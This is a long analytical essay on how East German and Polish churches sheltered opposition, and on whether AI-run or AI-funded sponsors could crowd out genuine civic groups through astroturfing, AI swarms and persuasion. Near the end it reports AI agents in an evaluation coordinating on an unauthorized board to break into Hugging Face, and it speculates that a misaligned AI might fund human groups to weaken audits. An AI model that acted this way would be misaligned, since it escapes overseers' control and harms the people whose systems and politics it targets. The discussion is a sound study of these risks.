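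On the night of 24 November 1987, Stasi officers broke into church premises to catch the staff printing *Grenzfall*, but found them printing *Umweltblätter*. They arrested everyone present and took the machines. Police had not searched church premises since the 1950s. The activists published a joint protest letter the next morning, according to *The Battle of Zion*, and Western media soon carried the news back into East Germany. Police arrested 22 people in all and released the last two that Saturday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E. Germans Free Last 2 From Raid*.

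The church's protection did not keep the police out, but it made the raid a scandal at home and abroad. The Stasi then took a quieter approach. Its minister, Erich Mielke, ordered his officers to strengthen people loyal to the Party within the church leadership, according to Stasi-Mediathek.

### Bishops who protected and restrained

Church leaders bargained with the state on behalf of their activists and often asked the activists for moderation in return. In 1987, under state pressure, they cancelled an annual peace workshop in East Berlin that had drawn several thousand people. Opposition groups then organized a "Church Congress from Below" beside the official one. They could legally meet only in a church, so they depended on the leaders they were criticizing, and Bishop Gottfried Forck let them use one. Ramet puts attendance at 1,200 and German History in Documents and Images at more than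 6,000, perhaps because they count different events.

The leaders had reasonable arguments for caution. *Church and State in the GDR* explains that they wanted to win human rights for all citizens, Christian or not, but warned against destabilizing the country because they believed peace in Europe required stability. A bishop who lost the state's tolerance would also have had no rooms to lend. Activists replied that this reasoning could justify almost any concession, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a given cancellation protected the groups or the bishop's good relations with officials.

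### What the Stasi files show

The Stasi relied more on secretly infiltrating the churches as détente obliged East Germany to look respectable, according to Clemens Vollnhals, who has studied the Stasi's church department. Gerhard Lotz, a senior lawyer in the Thuringian church, worked with the Stasi from 1955 under the code name "Karl". In Magdeburg, the Stasi placed one of its own officers, Detlev Hammer, in the church administration, where he held legal posts from 1974.

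Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer active in the Church, did more direct damage by informing on the conscientious objectors and dissidents he defended. When police arrested the singer Stephan Krawczyk and the director Freya Klier in early 1988, Schnur represented them and encouraged them to leave for the West, as the Stasi wanted. His clients learned in 1990 that he had been an informer.

Estimates usually put the share of pastors who informed for the Stasi at a few percent, though informers in church offices had an influence out of proportion to their number. According to an article for the History News Network, the church-led protests would probably have gathered strength much earlier without the informers. This is possible but cannot be tested, and the regime fell despite the Stasi's detailed knowledge of the groups.

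The hardest case is Manfred Stolpe, the Church's leading lawyer and its main negotiator with the state. He became premier of Brandenburg in 1990, and in January 1992 he disclosed that he had met Stasi officers regularly for years. The agency in charge of the Stasi files concluded that the Stasi had run him as an informer under the code name "Sekretär". Stolpe said he had never agreed to be an informer and had talked to the officers to help prisoners and protect the Church.

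*Die Mauer in den Koepfen* (1996), a critical radio essay, argues that East Germans had agreed before 1989 that anyone who secretly met the Stasi and passed on internal matters was an informer. Stolpe fits this definition. But a negotiator had to talk to whoever could release prisoners, and much of the Stasi's material on Stolpe, whose code name was "Sekretär", is missing, so the surviving files cannot establish how much he gave away and how much he obtained. Voters seem to have accepted his account, since his party won an outright majority in Brandenburg in September 1994.

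### The Leipzig peace prayers

St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig had held peace prayers every Monday at five o'clock since 1982. By 1988 the congregation included many people who had applied to emigrate and had little interest in praying. That summer the church superintendent, Friedrich Magirius, took control of the services from the activist groups that had been running them. The groups protested, and some moved their speeches to the square outside. His decision thus helped move the protest out of the church to a place where passers-by could join.

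On 4 September 1989, while Western journalists were in Leipzig for the trade fair, activists unfurled banners after the prayers at St Nicholas' Church and police tore them down. The crowd grew each week. On 9 October the authorities assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many people expected shooting. The Party sent several hundred of its members to fill the pews at St Nicholas'. Other churches also held prayers, and clergy called for non-violence. Loudspeakers across the city broadcast a similar appeal by the conductor Kurt Masur and five others, one of them a theologian who was a Stasi informer.

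About 70,000 people then walked round the inner ring road, and the police did not stop them. A week later the official press, which had just denounced "anti-socialist riots", reported that "tens of thousands of citizens" had demonstrated in Leipzig without disturbances, as quoted in Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025).

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) summarizes the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's argument that the protests grew because of what onlookers learned from the size of each crowd. A protest that is larger than people expected shows them that many others are also discontented, so more come the next time. If it is smaller than expected, the movement can collapse. People need repeated gatherings to make these comparisons, and the Monday prayers brought them together at a fixed time and place without anyone having to call a demonstration.

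### Poland's independent hierarchy

The Polish government tried and failed to control the Catholic hierarchy. In February 1953 it decreed that all church appointments needed its approval. The bishops refused, and that September the government arrested Cardinal Wyszyński and held him for three years in remote monasteries and convents. The Party leaders who freed him in 1956 needed public support, so they also gave up the decree and kept only a right to object to candidates.

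Polish officials could reject the Church's candidates for bishop but could not choose their own. They reportedly turned down several names for the archdiocese of Kraków before accepting Karol Wojtyła, whom they thought less interested in politics. In 1978 he became Pope John Paul II. His visit to Poland the next year drew millions of people to open-air Masses, where the Church's own volunteers kept order.

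Polish bishops also urged restraint. During the strikes of August 1980 that created Solidarity, Wyszyński called for moderation in a sermon, and state television broadcast parts of it, but the strikers carried on. When General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law on 13 December 1981, Wyszyński's successor, Józef Glemp, begged Poles not to fight one another, and the authorities broadcast that as well.

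Within days, however, Glemp set up a committee to help internees and their families. It found lawyers, collected parcels and distributed medicine from the West at a convent church in Warsaw. Parishes across the country hosted lectures, plays and exhibitions that the censors would have stopped elsewhere.

Father Jerzy Popiełuszko's monthly Mass for the Fatherland in Warsaw drew thousands. The government spokesman denounced the services, and Glemp considered sending the priest to study in Rome. On 19 October 1984 three officers from the interior ministry's church department kidnapped Popiełuszko, beat him and threw him into the Vistula. Hundreds of thousands came to his funeral. The government put the officers and a superior on public trial, a rare step in the Soviet bloc, and the court sent all four to prison.

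Being a priest did not save Popiełuszko from murder, but the regime could not hide the crime or close his parish, which became a place of pilgrimage. The security service also had informers among the clergy, perhaps a tenth of all priests or more. In January 2007 Stanisław Wielgus resigned as archbishop of Warsaw, two days after taking office, because files showed that he had agreed to cooperate with the service.

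By 1988 new strikes had convinced the government that it needed Solidarity's consent to economic reform. Churchmen arranged and attended the early meetings between the interior minister and Lech Wałęsa, and sat as observers at the Round Table talks of February to April 1989. Both sides trusted the Church to witness their promises. For the partly free election that June, many of Solidarity's campaign committees worked from parish halls, because the union had only just regained its legal status and had few offices.

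### Measuring the churches' effect

The best evidence on how far the churches spread protest comes from East Germany. In *Networks of Dissent*, Buggle, Deter and Lange (2025) collected the education and job histories of more than 1,600 Protestant pastors, worked out which of them knew one another, and compared these ties with weekly records of protest in 645 cities. If a city had a pastor with a tie to another city, its chance of a protest in a given week rose by up to 4.9 percentage points. That was an increase of more than 60 percent, which implies a starting chance of about 8 percent at most.

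Politically minded pastors might have chosen to live in rebellious cities, so Buggle and colleagues also looked only at ties from first jobs, which church authorities usually assigned. They also ran a placebo test on pastors without real personal ties. They estimate that without the networks, East Germany would have had 380 protests instead of 566 during the ten decisive weeks. This estimate does not measure what the churches contributed inside each city, such as rooms, and it cannot show whether 380 protests would have been enough. News might also have traveled by other routes, since most East Germans watched West German television.

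Karl-Dieter Opp and Christiane Gern (1993), in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, examined individual motives more directly. They used a representative survey from autumn 1990 that asked about 1,300 Leipzig residents about the previous year's protests. Political discontent led people to protest when they also thought their participation would make a difference. Friends mattered more than opposition groups, which had too few contacts to mobilize a large crowd. Respondents were recalling their behaviour after the protests had succeeded, and some may have described it too favourably.

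These findings can be reconciled. If everyone in Leipzig knew where to go on a Monday evening, friends could persuade each other to go, and the groups did not need to recruit 70,000 people. Between cities, strangers had no such meeting place, so a pastor who could telephone a former classmate mattered more.

### Emigration, economics and Gorbachev

Hungary opened its border with Austria on 11 September 1989, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it within weeks. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) argues that emigration and protest, which are usually alternatives, reinforced each other that autumn. Steven Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* examines this with detailed protest data. It finds that departures encouraged protest by showing how weak the regime was, but only until too many potential protesters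 had left.

In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern found that economic discontent did little to explain who joined the Leipzig marches. Economic problems may still have influenced the rulers. East Germany owed large sums to Western banks and governments, which gave Honecker a reason to care how arresting a pastor would look abroad. Poland's debts and shortages were worse and forced its government to negotiate.

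Mikhail Gorbachev's role was probably indispensable. Soviet tanks crushed an uprising across East Germany in June 1953, but in October 1989 Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Communist rule also ended that year in Czechoslovakia, where the state licensed every priest and churches sheltered much less opposition. The churches therefore cannot explain why the Soviet bloc fell, but they help explain where protest started in East Germany, how fast it spread and perhaps why it stayed peaceful.

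### What made a licensed body a shelter

| Body | Foreign ties | Income | Choice of leaders | Sheltered opposition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East German Protestants | Partner churches in West Germany | Members, Western churches, some state payments | The churches' own synods and leaders | Yes |
| Polish Catholics | Rome | Parishioners' gifts, Western aid | Rome, subject to state objections | Yes |
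| East German Catholics | Rome, West German Catholics | Members, Western churches | Rome | Rarely |
| Soviet Orthodox Church | World Council of Churches, under KGB supervision | Believers' offerings | Only men whom the state had cleared | Rarely, and bishops suspended priests who protested |
| China's Three-Self churches | Few, under official supervision | Members' offerings | Leaders acceptable to the Party | Rarely |

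Control over the choice of leaders best distinguishes the bodies that became shelters for opposition from those that did not. Even Father Gapon's assembly in St Petersburg, which took police money, became a shelter after officials stopped vetting its organizers. Independent income did not make shelters of the Orthodox Church and the Three-Self churches, which did not choose their own leaders.

Foreign ties helped a church when the regime wanted something from its foreign partners. Honecker wanted hard currency and respectability, and the West German churches could affect both. The Soviet government also let its Church's delegates travel widely, but their job was to defend that government abroad.

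Popular trust protected Polish bishops after 1956 because a government that arrested them would have faced opposition from most of the population. In East Germany, the main Protestant church claimed only 6.4 million members in 1986, down from 14.2 million in 1946, and activists came to it largely because they needed rooms to meet in. Its congregations shrank quickly once people could meet elsewhere.

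The churches' internal structure also mattered. *To Talk Jesus Is to Talk Politics* attributes the shelter in East Germany to a decentralized Protestant church, where a small group of pastors could act on their own. Pastor Simon could offer the Zion basement even though many of his colleagues would not have.

Five churches are too few to rank these conditions firmly, and the East German Catholic Church suggests that they are not sufficient for a church to shelter opposition. It had a head in Rome, money from the West and bishops whom the Party had not picked, and it rejected the phrase "church in socialism". Yet for most of the period its bishops told priests to stay out of politics, and the peace groups met in Protestant churches.

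## Whether AI-funded or AI-run organizations could crowd out human groups

Governments sponsored almost all the groups described so far, and a government can arrest people who insist on organizing outside them. Sponsors who have no police can now use AI to do some of the other work very cheaply, such as writing letters and inventing supporters. People already use it to fabricate public support, and AI companies already fund advocacy groups. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might one day sponsor human groups for its own ends, but nobody has documented a case.

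### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency's staff had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces them to CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

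The agency's security staff wrote to a small sample of the senders. Five replied. Two had sent the message and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing could be from about 15 to 95 percent. The agency said it could not draw a conclusion. It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick offers help with writing individual letters, and its chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, so many of the senders may have been real opponents who clicked a button.

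Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said it had informed residents about the cost of the rules, which almost 40 local governments also opposed. He did not say who paid. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

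Campaigns that hide their sponsor behind apparently ordinary citizens are much older than AI. In *Inauthentic Authenticity*, Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) trace the word for them, "astroturfing", to a remark that a Texas senator reportedly made in 1985 about a flood of letters against an alcohol tax. Lobbyists often set up a front group to run such a campaign, but the Los Angeles campaign shows that a sponsor can now skip the front group and go straight to the place where groups would have spoken.

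### Flooding a list

Flooding matters most where officials allot attention by the number of submissions. At China's UN review in 2024, 82 of the 162 NGO submissions did not take the government's side, so a random draw would have given their writers about half of the ten speaking slots. The table shows what would happen if AI let sponsors produce many more submissions like the other 80.

| Sponsored submissions | Share left to the 82 others | Expected slots out of ten |
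|---|---|---|
| 80 (the actual number) | 51% | 5.1 |
| 400 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 800 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 8,000 | 1% | 0.1 |

If there were ten times as many sponsored submitters, the others could expect less than one speaking slot between them. But only accredited NGOs may speak, so although AI can draft 800 submissions in an afternoon, that would not add any eligible speakers.

A public comment period usually has no such gate. Suppose five residents write their own letters to an agency that also receives 20,000 generated ones, and an official reads 100 at random. She has about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing any of the five. She could also use AI to group the letters by argument, which would let her find the five if they made a point the others did not. Flooding therefore does more damage when officials count comments than when they weigh the arguments in them.

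### Real people, generated words

Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, describe a method that they call cyborg propaganda. It works in four steps.

1. An organizer issues one instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill.
2. An AI model turns it into thousands of different messages, each in the style of the person who will post it.
3. Those people approve the messages and post them from their own accounts.
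4. The system measures which messages do well and adjusts the next instruction.

Older campaigns could be detected because they repeated the same text. In this method, the wording varies and every account belongs to a real person, so a search for bots finds none. Hacked emails appeared to show that Nashi paid for favourable comments, which people had to write. Here, commenters need to supply only their names and accounts.

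Tools that generate political content already have customers. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm, describe a system that profiles political targets and generates content, and campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's election in 2024. A journalist found that LogiVote, which writes individual comments for its users to post, had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Kunst and colleagues do not measure whether these tools change people's minds, and they say their case for regulation does not depend on whether they do.

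### AI swarms

An AI swarm does not need human volunteers. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt to responses and need little human oversight. They argue that swarms could join online communities and make a minority view look like a consensus. People might then change their opinions to match what others seem to think.

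This is mostly a forecast, and the article calls its predicted harms conditional. It also reports a reason for doubt, which is that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators are slow and expensive, limits that AI could remove. Later in the year, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first.

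The best-known test of coordination among AI agents is *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), which simulated the social network X. According to *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the simulation had 50 AI agents, ten of which were told to promote a fictitious candidate. In one version these ten knew only the goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they held strategy sessions and voted on a plan. Knowing their teammates produced almost as much coordination as the sessions did. The agents reposted each other's messages and copied whatever had worked. A larger version with 500 agents gave consistent results.

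The other 40 agents, which played ordinary users, were also AI, so the experiment shows that agents can organize a campaign without detailed instructions, but not that people would believe it.

### Persuasion and fundraising

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on people, from four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

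| Human persuaders | Change they produced | Extra change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at points in their own conversations, but they still lost to it by 4.1 points. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write at the speed and length of a human debater. Until then, its replies had averaged 294 words, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each. The AI apparently won by supplying more information in the same time, so it might do less well at a street stall or a church door, where both sides can only talk.

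In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. Independent groups in Russia and China rely heavily on private donors because official money comes with conditions. A sponsor with good AI could now compete with them for those donors, though small charities can use the same technology. The participants had already agreed to a conversation, so the experiment did not test whether strangers would reply to an unknown charity's message. It also did not test whether donors would become volunteers.

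### AI companies as sponsors

The best-documented case of an AI company sponsoring advocacy concerns OpenAI and child safety in California. In October 2025 the governor vetoed a chatbot bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense and OpenAI then proposed rival ballot measures, which they merged in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) says it wrote the merged measure and calls it the country's most comprehensive effort on AI safety for young people. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*.

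In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined child-safety advocates in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, which they said was too narrow and would limit families' right to sue. In their view, OpenAI had co-opted a critic. Common Sense could answer that it had won over its strongest opponent and kept most of what it wanted.

The same month, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organizations to endorse a set of proposals. Several told the San Francisco Standard that nobody had mentioned OpenAI's role, and at least two withdrew when they learned of it, according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. OpenAI was the coalition's only funder as of April, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge* reports that coalition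 members and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the country's strongest law on children and AI.

OpenAI had disclosed its role to the state. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California form it signed in January, lists the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". The groups that received the emails had evidently not looked up the form, and the emails gave them no reason to.

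Sometimes even the funder is in dispute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave 25 million dollars to Leading the Future, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the director of a linked non-profit, Build American AI, told a reporter that OpenAI was one of his four funders. The fund says that neither it nor its affiliates received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI says that neither the company nor the Brockmans gave to the non-profit. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the law does not require the non-profit to name its donors.

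In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million, on better terms, to a network of researchers who study AI and children. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, the researchers keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative findings. That meets one of Alan Pifer's three tests of independence, though a researcher who hopes for a second grant may still be careful about criticizing the company. All these cases involve OpenAI or its president, so they do not show how common such sponsorship is in the industry.

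None of the child-safety groups had to join. FairPlay refused and criticized OpenAI by name. Unlike an official sponsor in China, OpenAI had no power over FairPlay's registration.

### What AI makes cheaper and what still takes a state

| Part of regime control | What AI makes cheaper | What still takes state power |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | Charters, websites, newsletters, apparent members | Refusing to register anyone else |
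| Funding | Appeals to donors, grant applications | Compulsory dues, cutting off rivals' foreign money |
| Choosing leaders | Spokespeople who never disobey | Removing a bishop or a strike leader whom members chose |
| Monopoly | Filling feeds, inboxes and lists of applicants | Banning competitors |
| Information | Reading thousands of complaints and posts | Forcing people to answer, or running informers through threats |

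AI helps an organization's sponsor most with the tasks that consist of writing. It helps least with gaining a monopoly, since a sponsor without coercive power can only make rival groups harder to notice. That may still be enough to crowd them out of a grant round or a comment period.

A sponsor would also learn less from invented members, since AI personas have no real grievances, such as unpaid wages, to report. Kunst and colleagues warn that synthetic opinion makes it harder for institutions to work out what the public wants, and this would apply to the government that produced it. But invented members cannot turn the sponsor's own organization against it, as Father Gapon's members did in 1905.

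### If an AI were the sponsor

A misaligned AI might want fewer audits, weaker rules or more access to computers, and friendly human groups could help it get them. It could pay sincere people who already held views that suited it, as the Soviet police did with the Renovationists. Hiring people may not be hard. Kunst and colleagues mention a website, RentAHuman.ai, where people take paid tasks from AI systems. The AI would still need money and a person willing to sign for a bank account.

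The nearest real event to AI-run organizations crowding out human groups was a cyberattack. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorized message board. AI agents can evidently coordinate against their developers' wishes, but founding a charity is a very different task from breaking into a server.

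*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence without any AI planning it. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if each replacement makes sense to whoever chooses it.

Members could lose influence over an association that uses AI to do the work it once needed them for. Poland's official union federation turned against the government in 1988 partly because its chairman needed his members. A charity that used AI for all its appeals, casework and reports could lose every volunteer and carry on, so its volunteers would have no way to change its course. This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it may underrate how many people join a choir or a congregation for the company.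 It seems most plausible for organizations that mainly write letters and raise money.

### Reasons to expect less crowding out

Exposure can seriously damage a sponsored group, as the two withdrawals from OpenAI's coalition suggest. Alloing and colleagues cite research showing that people lose trust when they discover astroturfing. But genuine groups may lose trust too. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome exposure because it sows confusion, and that opponents can discredit real people by calling them bots. A small, little-known independent group would find that accusation hard to disprove.

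AI also helps small groups. It can draft a grant application for a river group with no paid staff, or turn a migrant worker's complaint into formal English. Kunst and colleagues say thousands of dissidents could publish at the same moment, so that the police could not single out whoever spoke first. They think coordination tools empower people only if poor groups can get them on similar terms to rich ones, users can see who gives the instructions and can really change the text, and the operator answers to the public. They judge that the commercial tools meet none of these conditions. Their evidence on the tools comes largely from the sellers' promotional material and a few investigations.

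Online crowds are also poor substitutes for organizations. In Leipzig in 1989, people marched because friends went with them, and online personas could not have filled the ring road. About 250 people joined the Los Angeles board's meeting online or in person, and their presence was much harder to fake than an email. Strikes and marches are therefore harder to fake than consultations, which take place largely on paper.

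### Disclosure and proof of humanity

Kunst and colleagues propose treating some coordination platforms like political committees, which must reveal their funders. A platform would have to register if it writes or selects what its users post, centrally directs the posts' timing and targeting, and is paid by a political actor to do so. The duty would fall on the operator and its funders, so users could still post what they like. CiviClick might meet the first two conditions, but it is less clear whether a consultant fighting an air-quality rule counts as a political actor.

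Existing laws leave gaps. California has required bots to identify themselves in political and commercial messages since 2019, but that rule does not cover a real person who posts generated text. The European Union's AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-written text on public matters unless a human has editorially reviewed it, and a quick approval might count as review. The problem with OpenAI's coalition was simpler. It had named its sponsor in an official filing, but the people it approached did not know who the sponsor was. They would have known if every request for an endorsement had to name the main funder.

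Governments can also use disclosure laws against their critics, as Russia has done with its foreign-agent law. A safer law would apply the same test to the government's supporters and critics, leave disputes to independent courts and attach no penalty to the label itself. Kunst and colleagues accept that their proposal would not work in authoritarian countries, where the government itself may be running the campaign.

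Agencies could also contact a sample of senders to check whether the emails they receive are genuine. If the Los Angeles agency had heard back from 400 randomly chosen senders instead of five, it could have estimated the share of false emails to within about five percentage points. Getting 400 replies would have taken persistence, and people who ignore such inquiries may differ from those who answer.

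Proof of humanity would go further by requiring a verified person behind every account on a platform. Schroeder and colleagues call this "no panacea" because millions of people online have no identity documents, thieves can take over verified accounts, and dissidents may need anonymity to speak safely. They suggest letting verified people post without revealing their names. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, describes one way to do that. An issuer gives each person a single credential, and cryptography prevents the issuer and the websites from linking it to what that person does online.

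The protection depends on who issues the credential. In China or Russia the issuer would probably be the state, which could refuse one to the pastor of a house church or a member of Memorial. Individuals would then face the problem that dual registration already poses for groups. Credentials would also do nothing to stop cyborg propaganda, because every participant in it is a real person.

In-person hearings are harder to flood, but they exclude people who cannot travel and expose those who attend to being photographed, as activists reported in Geneva. Written submissions are safer for dissidents who fear this, but they are also the easiest to flood with AI-generated text.
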